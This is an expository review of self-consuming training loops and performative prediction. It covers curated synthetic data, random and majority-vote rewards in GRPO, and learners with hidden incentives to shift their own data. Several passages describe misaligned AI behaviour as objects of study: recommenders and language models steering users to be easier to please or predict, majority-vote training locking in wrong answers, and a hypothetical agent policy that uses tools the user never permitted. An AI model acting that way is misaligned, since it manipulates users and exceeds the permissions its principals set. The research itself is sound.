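Real networks can't represent every distribution, so the exact recursion applies to them only approximately. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extend an earlier stability proof to this case. The earlier result, by Bertrand and colleagues, covered generated shares below one third. The new one allows any share if the best model in the family comes close enough to the real data. Let d be that model's distance from the real data, m the curvature of the loss, and h how fast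 the curvature can change from one data point to the next. Retraining that starts near the best model converges to it if hd is below m and

s/(1 − s) < m / (2hd)

At s = 0.9, m must be more than 18 times hd. A model family that fits poorly therefore needs more real data to avoid drifting.

### Keeping only the outputs people like

People select much of the generated content that ends up in training sets. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the public data set JourneyDB collected only enlarged pictures.

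In their model of this process, the generator draws K candidates and the user picks candidate z with probability proportional to exp(r(z)), where r is the user's reward. The next generator trains on the picks. A perfect refit gives

new p(z) = p(z) · H(z)

where H(z) is the average, over the other K − 1 candidates, of K · exp(r(z)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. H is above 1 for outputs that users like more than the alternatives and below 1 for the rest. It never exceeds K, so with two candidates no output can more than double its share in one round. With very many candidates, H(z) becomes exp(r(z)) divided by its average under the current model.

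Selection turns a loop that stays where it is into reinforcement learning. Consider a single gradient step on the selected outputs. Its average direction is

E[ H(z) · ∇ log p(z; θ) ], with z drawn from the current model

which is the policy gradient with H as the reward. If H is 1 for every output, the expectation is zero, so training on unselected text doesn't move the model. A full refit with very many candidates is exactly one step of natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 1. Nobody has to calculate a reward, and the trainer only has to fit the text that people kept.

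After t rounds, the outputs have probabilities proportional to p₀(z) · exp(t · r(z)), the same as the endpoint of training with a KL penalty of weight τ = 1/t. In the three-answer problem, 10 rounds bring A to the same 55% as τ = 0.1 did, and 30 rounds bring it to 98.5%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of exp(r)) / (its maximum)

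The rise can't go on forever, so the variance must go to zero. In the end the model produces only the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce, in the same relative proportions as at the start. Outputs with a lower reward disappear, even if users liked them almost as much.

This proof assumes unlimited samples. In the three-answer problem, selection from many candidates would give A an expected share of 14% in the first round. If the trainer keeps only 20 texts per round, there is still a 5% chance that none of the 20 is an A, and a model that copies the frequencies exactly would then never write A again. Sampled natural policy gradient has the same risk.

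### What real data changes

When a share 1 − s of the training data comes from a fixed reference, such as real text or the first model's output, the loop becomes

new p(z) = (1 − s) · ref(z) + s · p(z) · H(z)

The reference is no longer a fixed point, because selection always moves the model towards higher rewards. The table shows where the model converges in the three-answer problem when there are very many candidates and the reference is the untrained model.

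| Share of selected text, s | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Mixing equal parts of reference text and the model's own text almost cancels the effect of selection. Even 10% reference text keeps B at 31%, because it adds some B in every round. The reference text acts on the data, whereas a KL penalty acts on the model's probabilities.

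Ferbach and colleagues limit the drift with a simple argument. Since H is below K, an output's probability relative to the reference can't exceed a number c for which c = (1 − s) + s · K · c. Solving for c gives

c = (1 − s)/(1 − sK)

so the KL divergence from the reference is at most ln c. This works only if s is below 1/K. With Midjourney's four candidates, the guarantee requires more than 75% reference data. At 80% the bound on the divergence is ln 4, or 1.4.

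Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, tested the theory. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and the selection rule kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the generated pictures came to show aeroplanes. In another test the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class shares still became increasingly uneven, because some classes are easier for the classifier to recognise than others. When two thirds of the training data were real, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

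Mixing in real data doesn't always protect the loop if some of the people selecting outputs are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports runs on CIFAR-10 in which attackers chose pictures to turn the model away from what users preferred. Adding a limited number of real pictures moved the output closer to the real distribution but was not enough to defend against the attack. That fits the recursion, since real pictures carry no information about which outputs honest users would have chosen.

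### When the users change too

In the settings so far, users want the same things in every round. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose audience shifts, on the idea that groups the model serves badly stop using it and so contribute fewer prompts.

One task was to continue American news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the share of left-leaning ones fell by a fixed amount in each generation. After three generations, a classifier judged the political leaning of continuations of 1,000 test articles. The table gives the share of right-leaning continuations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For an unbiased model, this share would be close to 50%.

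| Training method | Text | Start | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the previous model | Real | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning the previous model | Model-written | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Retraining from the base model | Real | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Retraining from the base model | Model-written | 55.9% | 64.9% |

The changing audience alone accounts for a rise of 4 to 5 points, which also appears with real text. Model-written text adds another 11.6 points when each generation builds on the last, and 4 points when each one starts again from the base model. This is probably because restarting from the base model limits drift, whereas successive fine-tuning carries each generation's drift into the next. With model-written text, the quality score fell from 2.54 to about 2.3 out of 3 under both methods. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 58.2% to about 56.6%.

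On this task, keeping all the earlier text slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it, as one would expect if the model's text has errors in the same direction each time. On another task, which measured a preference for non-creative writing, keeping all the earlier text brought the bias close to its level with real data. The best result on the news task came from generating four continuations per prompt, choosing among them with a reward for fluency and similarity to the real continuation, and sampling more from the shrinking group.

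In mathematics, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the generations, but overall accuracy also fell, so this was not a gain in fairness.

Wang and colleagues had no data on how real users respond, so the audience in their experiment changed on a preset schedule, whatever the model wrote. The runs therefore show how model-written text amplifies a shift in the audience but can't show whether the model would cause one.

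Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this link mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Users choose among candidates as in Ferbach and colleagues' model, but the reward of an output depends on how well its features match the users' current preferences. After each round, those preferences move a fraction b of the way towards the average features of what the model now produces.

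Without reference data, any output can become a fixed point, where the model produces only that output and users like it best. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that an output wins if it starts with nearly all the probability and users' initial preferences are close to its features. The outcome then depends on the initial probabilities and preferences rather than on a fixed standard of quality.

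An experiment on CIFAR-10 ran for 20 rounds with b = 0.01 and users who chose sharply. In each round, a generator made 10,000 pictures and selection kept 5,000. If users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. If they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real pictures, both starting points led to nearly equal shares of all ten classes. GPT-2, a small language model, gave similar results on news in four categories. The share of sports rose above 90% within ten rounds if users initially preferred it.

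The theory guarantees a single endpoint for every start if

s · (4 · exp(2c) + (2 + 4c) · exp(4c)) < 1

where c measures how sharply users choose. The experiments used c = 5, for which s would have to be below about one part in ten billion. The condition is far too strict, even for users who choose at random (c = 0). It then asks for s below 1/6, although the mixture recursion converges for any s below 1.

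A simplified version of their model gives a better idea of the real threshold. Suppose that each picture's features are just its class, that there are very many candidates, that the real pictures are spread evenly over the ten classes, and that training is perfect. At rest, the users' preference for a class equals its share p, which satisfies

p = (1 − s)/10 + s · p · exp(5p) / (average of exp(5p) over the model's output)

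If s is below about 0.43, an even split is the only solution in which at most one class stands out. Between 0.43 and 0.67, the even split is stable, but so is a state in which one class dominates. At s = 0.5, for instance, one class can hold 50% while the others hold 5.5% each. Above 0.67, the even split is unstable, and any small preference grows.

This agrees with a run at s = 0.5 in which aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. But the experiments can't show where users' preferences would settle. With b = 0.01, users keep 82% of their original preference after 20 rounds, so the model was responding to almost fixed preferences. A faster drift, at b = 0.3, first weakened the preference for aeroplanes because the early output was mixed. Once aeroplanes became more common in the output, the preference recovered and lock-in followed more slowly.

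A platform can also choose the reference data to keep minority content from disappearing. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output, at the lowest cost. Their method ensures that the real pictures alone supply that much, whatever the users select. If each protected class makes up 24.3% of the real pictures, and real pictures make up 33% of the training data, each class gets 8%. Four such classes need at least 32% of the training data to be real, so the synthetic share, s, can't go above 0.68.

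In the test, this mixture kept the four classes between 8.4% and 11.3% after 20 rounds. An even mixture at s = 0.5 cost slightly less but left all four below 8%. An even mixture at s = 0.2 met the target at about 1.5 times the cost.

The guarantee depends on the model learning the mixture accurately, and GPT-2 did not. When the platform wanted 15% of the output to be world news, the researchers had to compensate by aiming for 40% in the calculation, and the model still produced only 14%.

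## Language models rewarded at random or by their own vote

Users who pick their favourite outputs give the loop an outside signal, however unreliable. Two kinds of experiment weaken that signal much further. One rewards answers by coin toss, and the other rewards an answer if it agrees with most of the model's own answers.

If every answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, regardless of its content, the expected reward is 1/2 for every policy. Every policy is then both stable and a performative optimum, so in theory training has no direction. But a model trained this way in 2025 solved far more mathematics problems after training than before.

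### Twenty-one points from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the training questions and the algorithm fixed and changed only the rule for scoring answers. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, before training. The table shows its gain under each rule after 300 training steps.

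| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| it matches such a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts anything in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probability 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Only a probability of zero produced no change. The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward rule except the random one, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse unless the rewards carried real information.

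Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which it could not run, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training on coin-toss rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the measured gain.

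The model benefited from the habit even without training. Forcing it to begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, whereas the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the use of an answer box no longer worked, but rewarding wrong majority answers produced the same gain on MATH-500 as before.

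### How the cap in GRPO can favour habits

All these runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as the DeepSeek run did. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group of 16. When the rewards are coin tosses, these scores average zero whatever the answer is, so the first update of each round does not, on average, push the model in any direction.

Later updates in the round are different because of the cap on the ratio of new to old probabilities. In these runs the model wrote 1,024 answers per round and used them for eight updates. If an answer has a positive score, GRPO raises a token's probability only until it is 20% above its value at the start of the round. If the score is negative, GRPO lowers the probability only until it is 20% below. With random scores, this has three effects:

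- While the probability stays within 20% of its old value, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
- Above that range, only the downward pushes remain.
- Below it, only the upward pushes remain.

The cap therefore pulls each probability back towards its value at the start of the round. Shao and colleagues point out that this pull is lopsided. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, but it is pushed up if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed back if it rises above 0.024 or falls below 0.016.

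Log-odds is the natural scale for measuring distance in a softmax policy. On this scale, the token at probability 0.02 is 0.19 from its upper limit and 0.23 from its lower one, while a token at one half is equally far from both. So random rewards tend to make a token more common if its probability is above one half and rarer if it is below. Each new round sets fresh limits around the latest probabilities.

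To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the cap in three ways, two of which left only one update per round. Without the cap, neither accuracy nor the share of answers with code rose reliably over 650 steps. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of the paper, but presented the cap as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree, concluding that the cap provides no useful learning signal under random rewards. They prove an upper limit on its contribution to the update, and that limit shrinks with the learning rate. They argue that the cap makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues mostly found none in Llama.

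### Questions the model had already seen

The gains may also come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

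For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as long sums of fractions and squares, and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards raised the model's average score above its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, since exact decimals are so hard to hit, while the random reward was all or nothing.

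Wu and colleagues agree that the cap favours likely tokens but disagree about which tokens those are. On MATH-500 the correct answers have high probabilities because the model has memorised them, so random rewards make the model produce them more often. In the 10-step problems a typical token has a probability near one half, where the pushes balance. Wu and colleagues also found that a chat template in the prompt considerably lowers the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restores the accuracy it has without the template.

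Memorization probably doesn't fully explain why these rewards can raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, though it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story. Still, on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, caps and models. It adds that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

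### Whether separate runs end alike

Without the cap, random rewards should lead separate runs to different habits. In a simple model of the code habit, let p be the probability that the language model uses code. Each coin-toss update changes the log-odds of p by an amount that averages zero and has a typical size proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 99% the changes are a fifth as large as at 50%, so the log-odds need about 25 times as many updates to move the same distance. A run wanders until the language model almost always or almost never uses code, and then stays there for a long time.

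If the updates are small, a run that starts at 65% has about a 57% chance of reaching 99% before 1%. With the accuracies above, runs that reach 99% first would score about 61%, and runs that reach 1% first would score about 28%.

Shao and colleagues saw something similar when they switched off the cap but kept the eight updates per round. Runs with different random seeds diverged widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. When they removed the cap by making only one update per round, accuracy stayed in a narrow range, but those runs also made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift.

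*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Its experiments started from OLMo checkpoints saved at various points in pre-training. Early checkpoints barely improved under either random or correct rewards, and later ones improved under correct rewards. Some random-reward runs from checkpoints in between also reached high accuracy. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so these runs can only have brought out an ability already within the starting model's reach.

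None of these comparisons measures how much runs with correct rewards differ from each other. A checker rewards the same final answers in every run, so successful runs should agree on those answers. They can still reach them in different ways, because the checker scores all correct solutions alike, and chance can favour one style just as it does under random rewards.

### How much variety correct rewards should cost

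The usual measure of a policy's variety is its entropy, which is high when many answers share the probability and zero when one answer has it all. The formula that Chen and colleagues quote for the change in entropy after one small update is

change in entropy ≈ −(covariance of an answer's log-probability and its score)

Entropy therefore falls if the answers that score well are already common, and rises if they are rare. Suppose there are only two answers and the right one starts with a probability of 10%. As it becomes more likely, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, when the answers are equally likely, then falls to 0.06 when the right one reaches 99%. For random scores, the covariance is zero, so the formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues observed a change anyway and attribute it mainly to the cap, which the formula leaves out.

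A language model can write many texts that reach the same correct answer. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, exact natural policy gradient ends with only the correct texts in their original proportions, as does retraining on selected outputs. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting one is ln(1/initial success rate). For a model that is right half the time, this is 0.69 for a whole answer, or less than 0.001 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens. If all texts were equally likely at the start, entropy would fall by the same amount. The reward therefore requires very little loss of variety, and a larger loss must come from chance, the cap, or parameters shared between questions.

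Researchers disagree on whether a loss of entropy is harmful. Chen and colleagues cite one group who warn that entropy can collapse, leaving a policy stuck on a narrow set of mediocre answers, and another who report that accuracy rises steadily as entropy falls. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found that lowering entropy is not enough to improve accuracy.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code shows that correct rewards need not narrow a model's style the way random rewards do. After 150 steps with correct rewards, the model used code for 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 before training, and solved 78.2% of them all. With random rewards, it used code for 410 and solved 65.0%.

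### The model's own majority as the checker

A trainer without an answer key can ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on the test questions in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the 64.

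| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain there is about eight questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Contamination may inflate the Qwen results, but it is a poor explanation for Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500, since Llama could complete hardly any of those problems from memory. However, Shao and colleagues ran the published code on ten models and found that the method often failed outside the Qwen family, though they had not tuned the settings for each model.

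Voting helps because a majority can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has one right answer and one popular wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 64 answers is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposes nearly the same method and predicts that it will work as long as the majority stays more accurate than single answers in every round.

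*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a vote can go wrong: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win the sample by chance. More votes make a chance winner less likely, but if the most common answer is wrong, they make it more likely to win. In the example with 45%, the right answer would win 35% of the time with 16 votes and less often with 64.

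### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose all 16 answers to a question agree on a wrong answer. Each one matches the majority and earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is also 1, so every relative score is zero and the model doesn't change.

When a model is rewarded by its own majority vote, an occasional right answer doesn't move it away from a wrong consensus. If one of 16 answers is right and the other 15 agree on the same wrong one, the right answer earns 0 and the others earn 1. After GRPO's scaling, the right answer gets a score of −3.9 and each wrong one gets +0.26, so the update makes the right answer even rarer. A real checker would reverse the signs of these scores.

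Rewarding a model by its own vote is performative because the reward depends on the policy. A unanimous policy earns the highest possible reward, 1, so it is both a stable point and a performative optimum, whichever answer it gives. A question with 50 possible answers has 50 such points, one of which is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in training under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most common answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The three-answer problem has the same lock-in, but here it happens even with exact gradients.

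If every question had its own parameters, training could raise accuracy only to the share of questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was right. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose above this level, so practice on some questions must have corrected the model's most common answers to others.

### When every question gets the same answer

Shared parameters can also spread a bad habit across questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. At step 846 the model worked out the correct results for a question about dissolving sucrose (68.4 grams) and one about the top speed of a wheel (a formula), but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Its answers to each question all agreed, so they earned the full reward.

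The average reward can explain this, but the result for a single question can't, because 0 was presumably not the model's most common answer to either question at the start. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise earns an average reward of about 0.7 on it, while a model that always answers 0 earns 1. On a question where the answers are widely scattered, 0 might win the vote by chance, and the resulting updates could make 0 more likely on all questions.

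Such declines don't seem to be rare. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training on a mathematics data set ended in a sharp fall for all three Qwen models it tested. Its own method, which also uses reworded versions of the questions, kept the accuracy of the votes steady. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) concludes from the published work that it is still unclear when training without labels succeeds.

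Freezing the labels removes the incentive to converge on an arbitrary answer. In Shao and colleagues' majority-vote run, the untrained model voted once, before training, and the labels never changed, so a policy that answered 0 everywhere would fail almost every question. But frozen labels also keep the untrained model's mistakes, while labels voted on again during training can improve as the model does.

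### A convergence proof and the policies it leaves out

Collapse is hard to square with proofs that self-improving training converges to the best policy. One such proof, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, concerns an algorithm called SAIL, which is designed for the shift in data that occurs as a model learns. SAIL's original objective may lack the curvature that convergence proofs like to assume. The paper adds a KL penalty and proves that, as long as the parameters stay within a bounded range, the new objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

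(slope of the objective)² ≥ 2m · (best value − current value)

Here m plays the role that curvature played in the bank example. The condition rules out flat places other than the best policy and lets each gradient step close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The paper also proves that the amount of data needed grows almost linearly with the required precision.

The condition depends heavily on the bounded range. In one example, a question has two answers worth 1 and 0, the reference model chooses each half the time, and the KL penalty has weight τ = 0.5. The best policy then gives the right answer 88% of the time. If the log-odds may range from −5 to 5, the condition holds with m of about 0.0005. If they may range from −10 to 10, m falls to about 0.00000007, because the slope is nearly zero for a policy that gives the right answer once in 22,000 attempts. Without any bound, no positive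 m works.

The guarantee is useful only if the bound is tight, because the time to convergence can grow like 1/m. Some bound always holds for a real network, since its parameters are finite, but a tight one excludes the policies that have nearly stopped giving the right answer. The proof also uses the penalty, and Shao and colleagues trained without one.

### Two programs that run one model

The theory assumes that the trainer updates the same policy that writes the answers, which is only approximately true in large training systems. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one program generates the answers quickly and another computes the updates precisely. The two programs differ in numerical precision and other details, so they give different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters.

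The differences add up over long answers. If the two programs differ by 1% per token in random directions, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer typically differ by about a third. If all the differences went in the same direction, one probability would be about 21,000 times the other.

The training and sampling programs have slightly different policies, so a batch that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy from the first update. An update can raise the expected reward of the training program's policy while lowering that of the sampling program's policy, which is the one people will use. Training may settle on a policy that is not the best for either program.

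To reduce the problem, Liang and colleagues compute each update relative to the probabilities of the program that wrote the answers. They then load the new parameters into that program and keep the update only if a check run there suggests it does no harm. They tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, generating answers at very low precision, which makes the mismatch unusually large. Their method had the best average performance of the methods compared, and training was more stable. A system with a smaller mismatch would presumably gain less.

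### How far a checker resembles a stable signal

An answer checker seems to play the same role as the fixed video quality in Hardt's model, because it doesn't depend on the policy and adds the same information in every round. A coin-toss reward has no such fixed part, and when the vote changes with the policy, the whole reward comes from the policy.

The comparison fails when the reward combines correctness with the majority vote. In Hardt's model, any positive weight on quality eventually produces the right ranking if the penalty is large enough. Suppose instead that an answer earns w for being correct and 1 − w for matching the majority, and that the model almost always gives the same wrong answer. The wrong answer then earns 1 − w and the right one earns w, so training favours the right answer only if w is above one half. The vote's influence jumps when the majority changes, whereas Hardt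 assumes a response proportional to the prediction.

Even a perfect checker falls short of a stable signal in another way, because it scores only the answers that the model writes, and a score of 0 doesn't reveal the right answer. A model that almost never writes the right answer can therefore stay stuck, as in the three-answer problem. Hardt's platform, in contrast, observes watch time for every kind of video in every round, because he assumes that no kind disappears.

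## A learner with an incentive to change its own data

A news site that predicts what its readers will click can become more accurate by learning their tastes or by changing its readership until the clicks are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call the first learning and the second steering, and a designer usually wants only the learning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training methods lead a learner to steer.

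Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Designers can benefit from a hidden incentive, but a change in the training method can reveal it even if the scoring stays the same. To find out when this happens, they built two tasks so small that any learner able to detect the incentive should follow it.

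### Two small tests

In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner's guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be zero in the next round. If each number otherwise has a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the number that controls the other raises the error on that number by about 0.25 but removes the error of 1 on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. In the terms used for the bank example, guessing 0 for both is the stable point, and the performative optimum lies just above 0.5. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing 0.

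The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so only the immediate reward counts and the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means later effects have shaped the agent's behaviour.

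Plain gradient training passed both tests almost every time.

### How selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it scores the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes the learning rates. Each learner still trained only on its immediate error or reward. With large populations, many learners now failed, by guessing above 0.5 or by cooperating. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select.

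The gradient updates treat the current state as given, but the outer loop compares learners by results that include the effects of their earlier actions. It therefore measures something close to performative risk, because it tries many learners and keeps those that do best on the data their own actions produced.

Selection produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, which gave the outer loop no longer a horizon than the learner's. The researchers attribute this to learners' tendency to repeat their last move. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated before and earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5, so selecting on one round's reward favours cooperators. As a check, they replaced selection with an outer loop that used policy gradient to raise the total reward over each interval, and this produced cooperation only when intervals were longer than one round.

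Some learners failed without any outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 averages the rewards that each move has earned and usually picks the move with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. While the agent cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5, so the average for defecting rises until the agent switches. From the next round on, defecting earns −0.5, so its average falls and the agent switches back. The agent keeps switching, much as the agent in the two rooms did under SARSA, and both averages hover around −0.07. The researchers had started the agent with one bad memory of defecting, and without it every run learned to defect.

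The proposed remedy, context swapping, separates a learner from the effects of its moves. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and shifts every learner to the next copy after each round. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so cooperating no longer improves its rank in the population. In both tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

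### A simulated news site

The recommendation simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round a reader arrives, and a small neural network picks the top article and learns from what the reader clicks. Showing a reader an article raises that reader type's interest in the article's topic. Readers who like what they see also become more loyal, so their type arrives more often. The readership therefore changes under any training method, and the experiment tested whether selection adds to the change.

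Over 20 runs, networks under selection for accuracy became accurate sooner than networks without it. Their readership and their readers' interests also shifted faster, and the interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred rounds, the readership typically consisted of a single type. Among equally accurate networks, selection was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. This comparison is confounded because a narrower readership is easier to predict. The pattern also depended on the readership being roughly even at the start and changing faster than readers' interests.

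Context swapping failed here. Without selection the networks learned more slowly, and with selection the readers changed about as much as before. The copies of the site drift apart, so a network that moves between them has to serve different readers in each round. Context swapping seems to work only when the copies stay alike, which rules it out in many cases where a learner's influence builds up over time.

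### Drifting with the data or earning from the drift

The news site changes its readers with or without selection, but only selection rewards a network for changing them. Among the earlier cases, refitting a bank's model or refitting a language model on its own text doesn't reward the model for changing its data, but policy gradient and choosing among runs do. Keeping the best of several random seeds is a mild form of selection. It is harmless if the runs are scored on a fixed test, but not if each run is scored by users it has influenced.

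Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for making its own text easier to predict. Suppose half of all training texts begin with word A, which is always followed by the same word, and the other half begin with B, which is followed by one of eight equally likely words. A model that gave A a probability of 99% would write much more predictable text. But the training texts would still begin with B half the time, so the model's loss would rise from 1.73 to 3.35, and training keeps A at 50%. Refitting the model on its own text would also leave A at 50%. Now suppose the trainer lets the model write the texts and rewards it for predicting them well. A model that always starts with A predicts every word perfectly, and policy gradient pushes the model toward this behavior because the first word gets credit for the reward of the whole text.

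On-policy training always credits early words for later results. A trainer wants this when an early step sets up a correct proof, but in a long conversation it also credits a remark that makes the user easier to please.

A model trained on fixed text can still look ahead in some ways. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training also adjusts a model's early computations to help with later words, and that predicting a good chess move requires looking several moves ahead. A model may learn influence-seeking habits even if training gives it no incentive to seek influence, because many texts describe people who seek power, and a good predictor learns to continue such texts.

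*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a 2023 post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. Describing the game in a prompt would be easy, but a model that cooperates may only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. Fine-tuning the model on immediate reward inside the game would give clearer evidence, and according to the post, a failure there would be a serious warning. The model might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

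### Two policies that training cannot tell apart

Even a learner with no incentive to move its data may settle on an unintended goal. For example, suppose an agent does office work with software tools. Policy P uses a helpful tool if the user has permitted it, and otherwise asks first. Policy Q uses any helpful tool. In every training task, the user has permitted all the available tools.

P and Q then act alike in every state that training visits, so they produce the same trajectories and earn the same reward, which we can take to be the maximum. Both are stable performative optima. A test on 10,000 fresh training tasks would give both the same score, with a margin of error of 0.014. Suppose that after release, 5% of tasks offer a helpful tool that the user has not permitted. In those tasks, P asks for permission, while Q uses the tool without it.

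Exploration during training would not reveal the difference. The agent that never entered the room with two buttons was only locally stable, and it could have found a better reward by trying the door. Here, no action in training leads to a forbidden tool. The policy gradient averages over sampled states, so it does not directly shape the agent's behaviour in states that were never sampled. That behaviour depends on parameters that training adjusted for other purposes.

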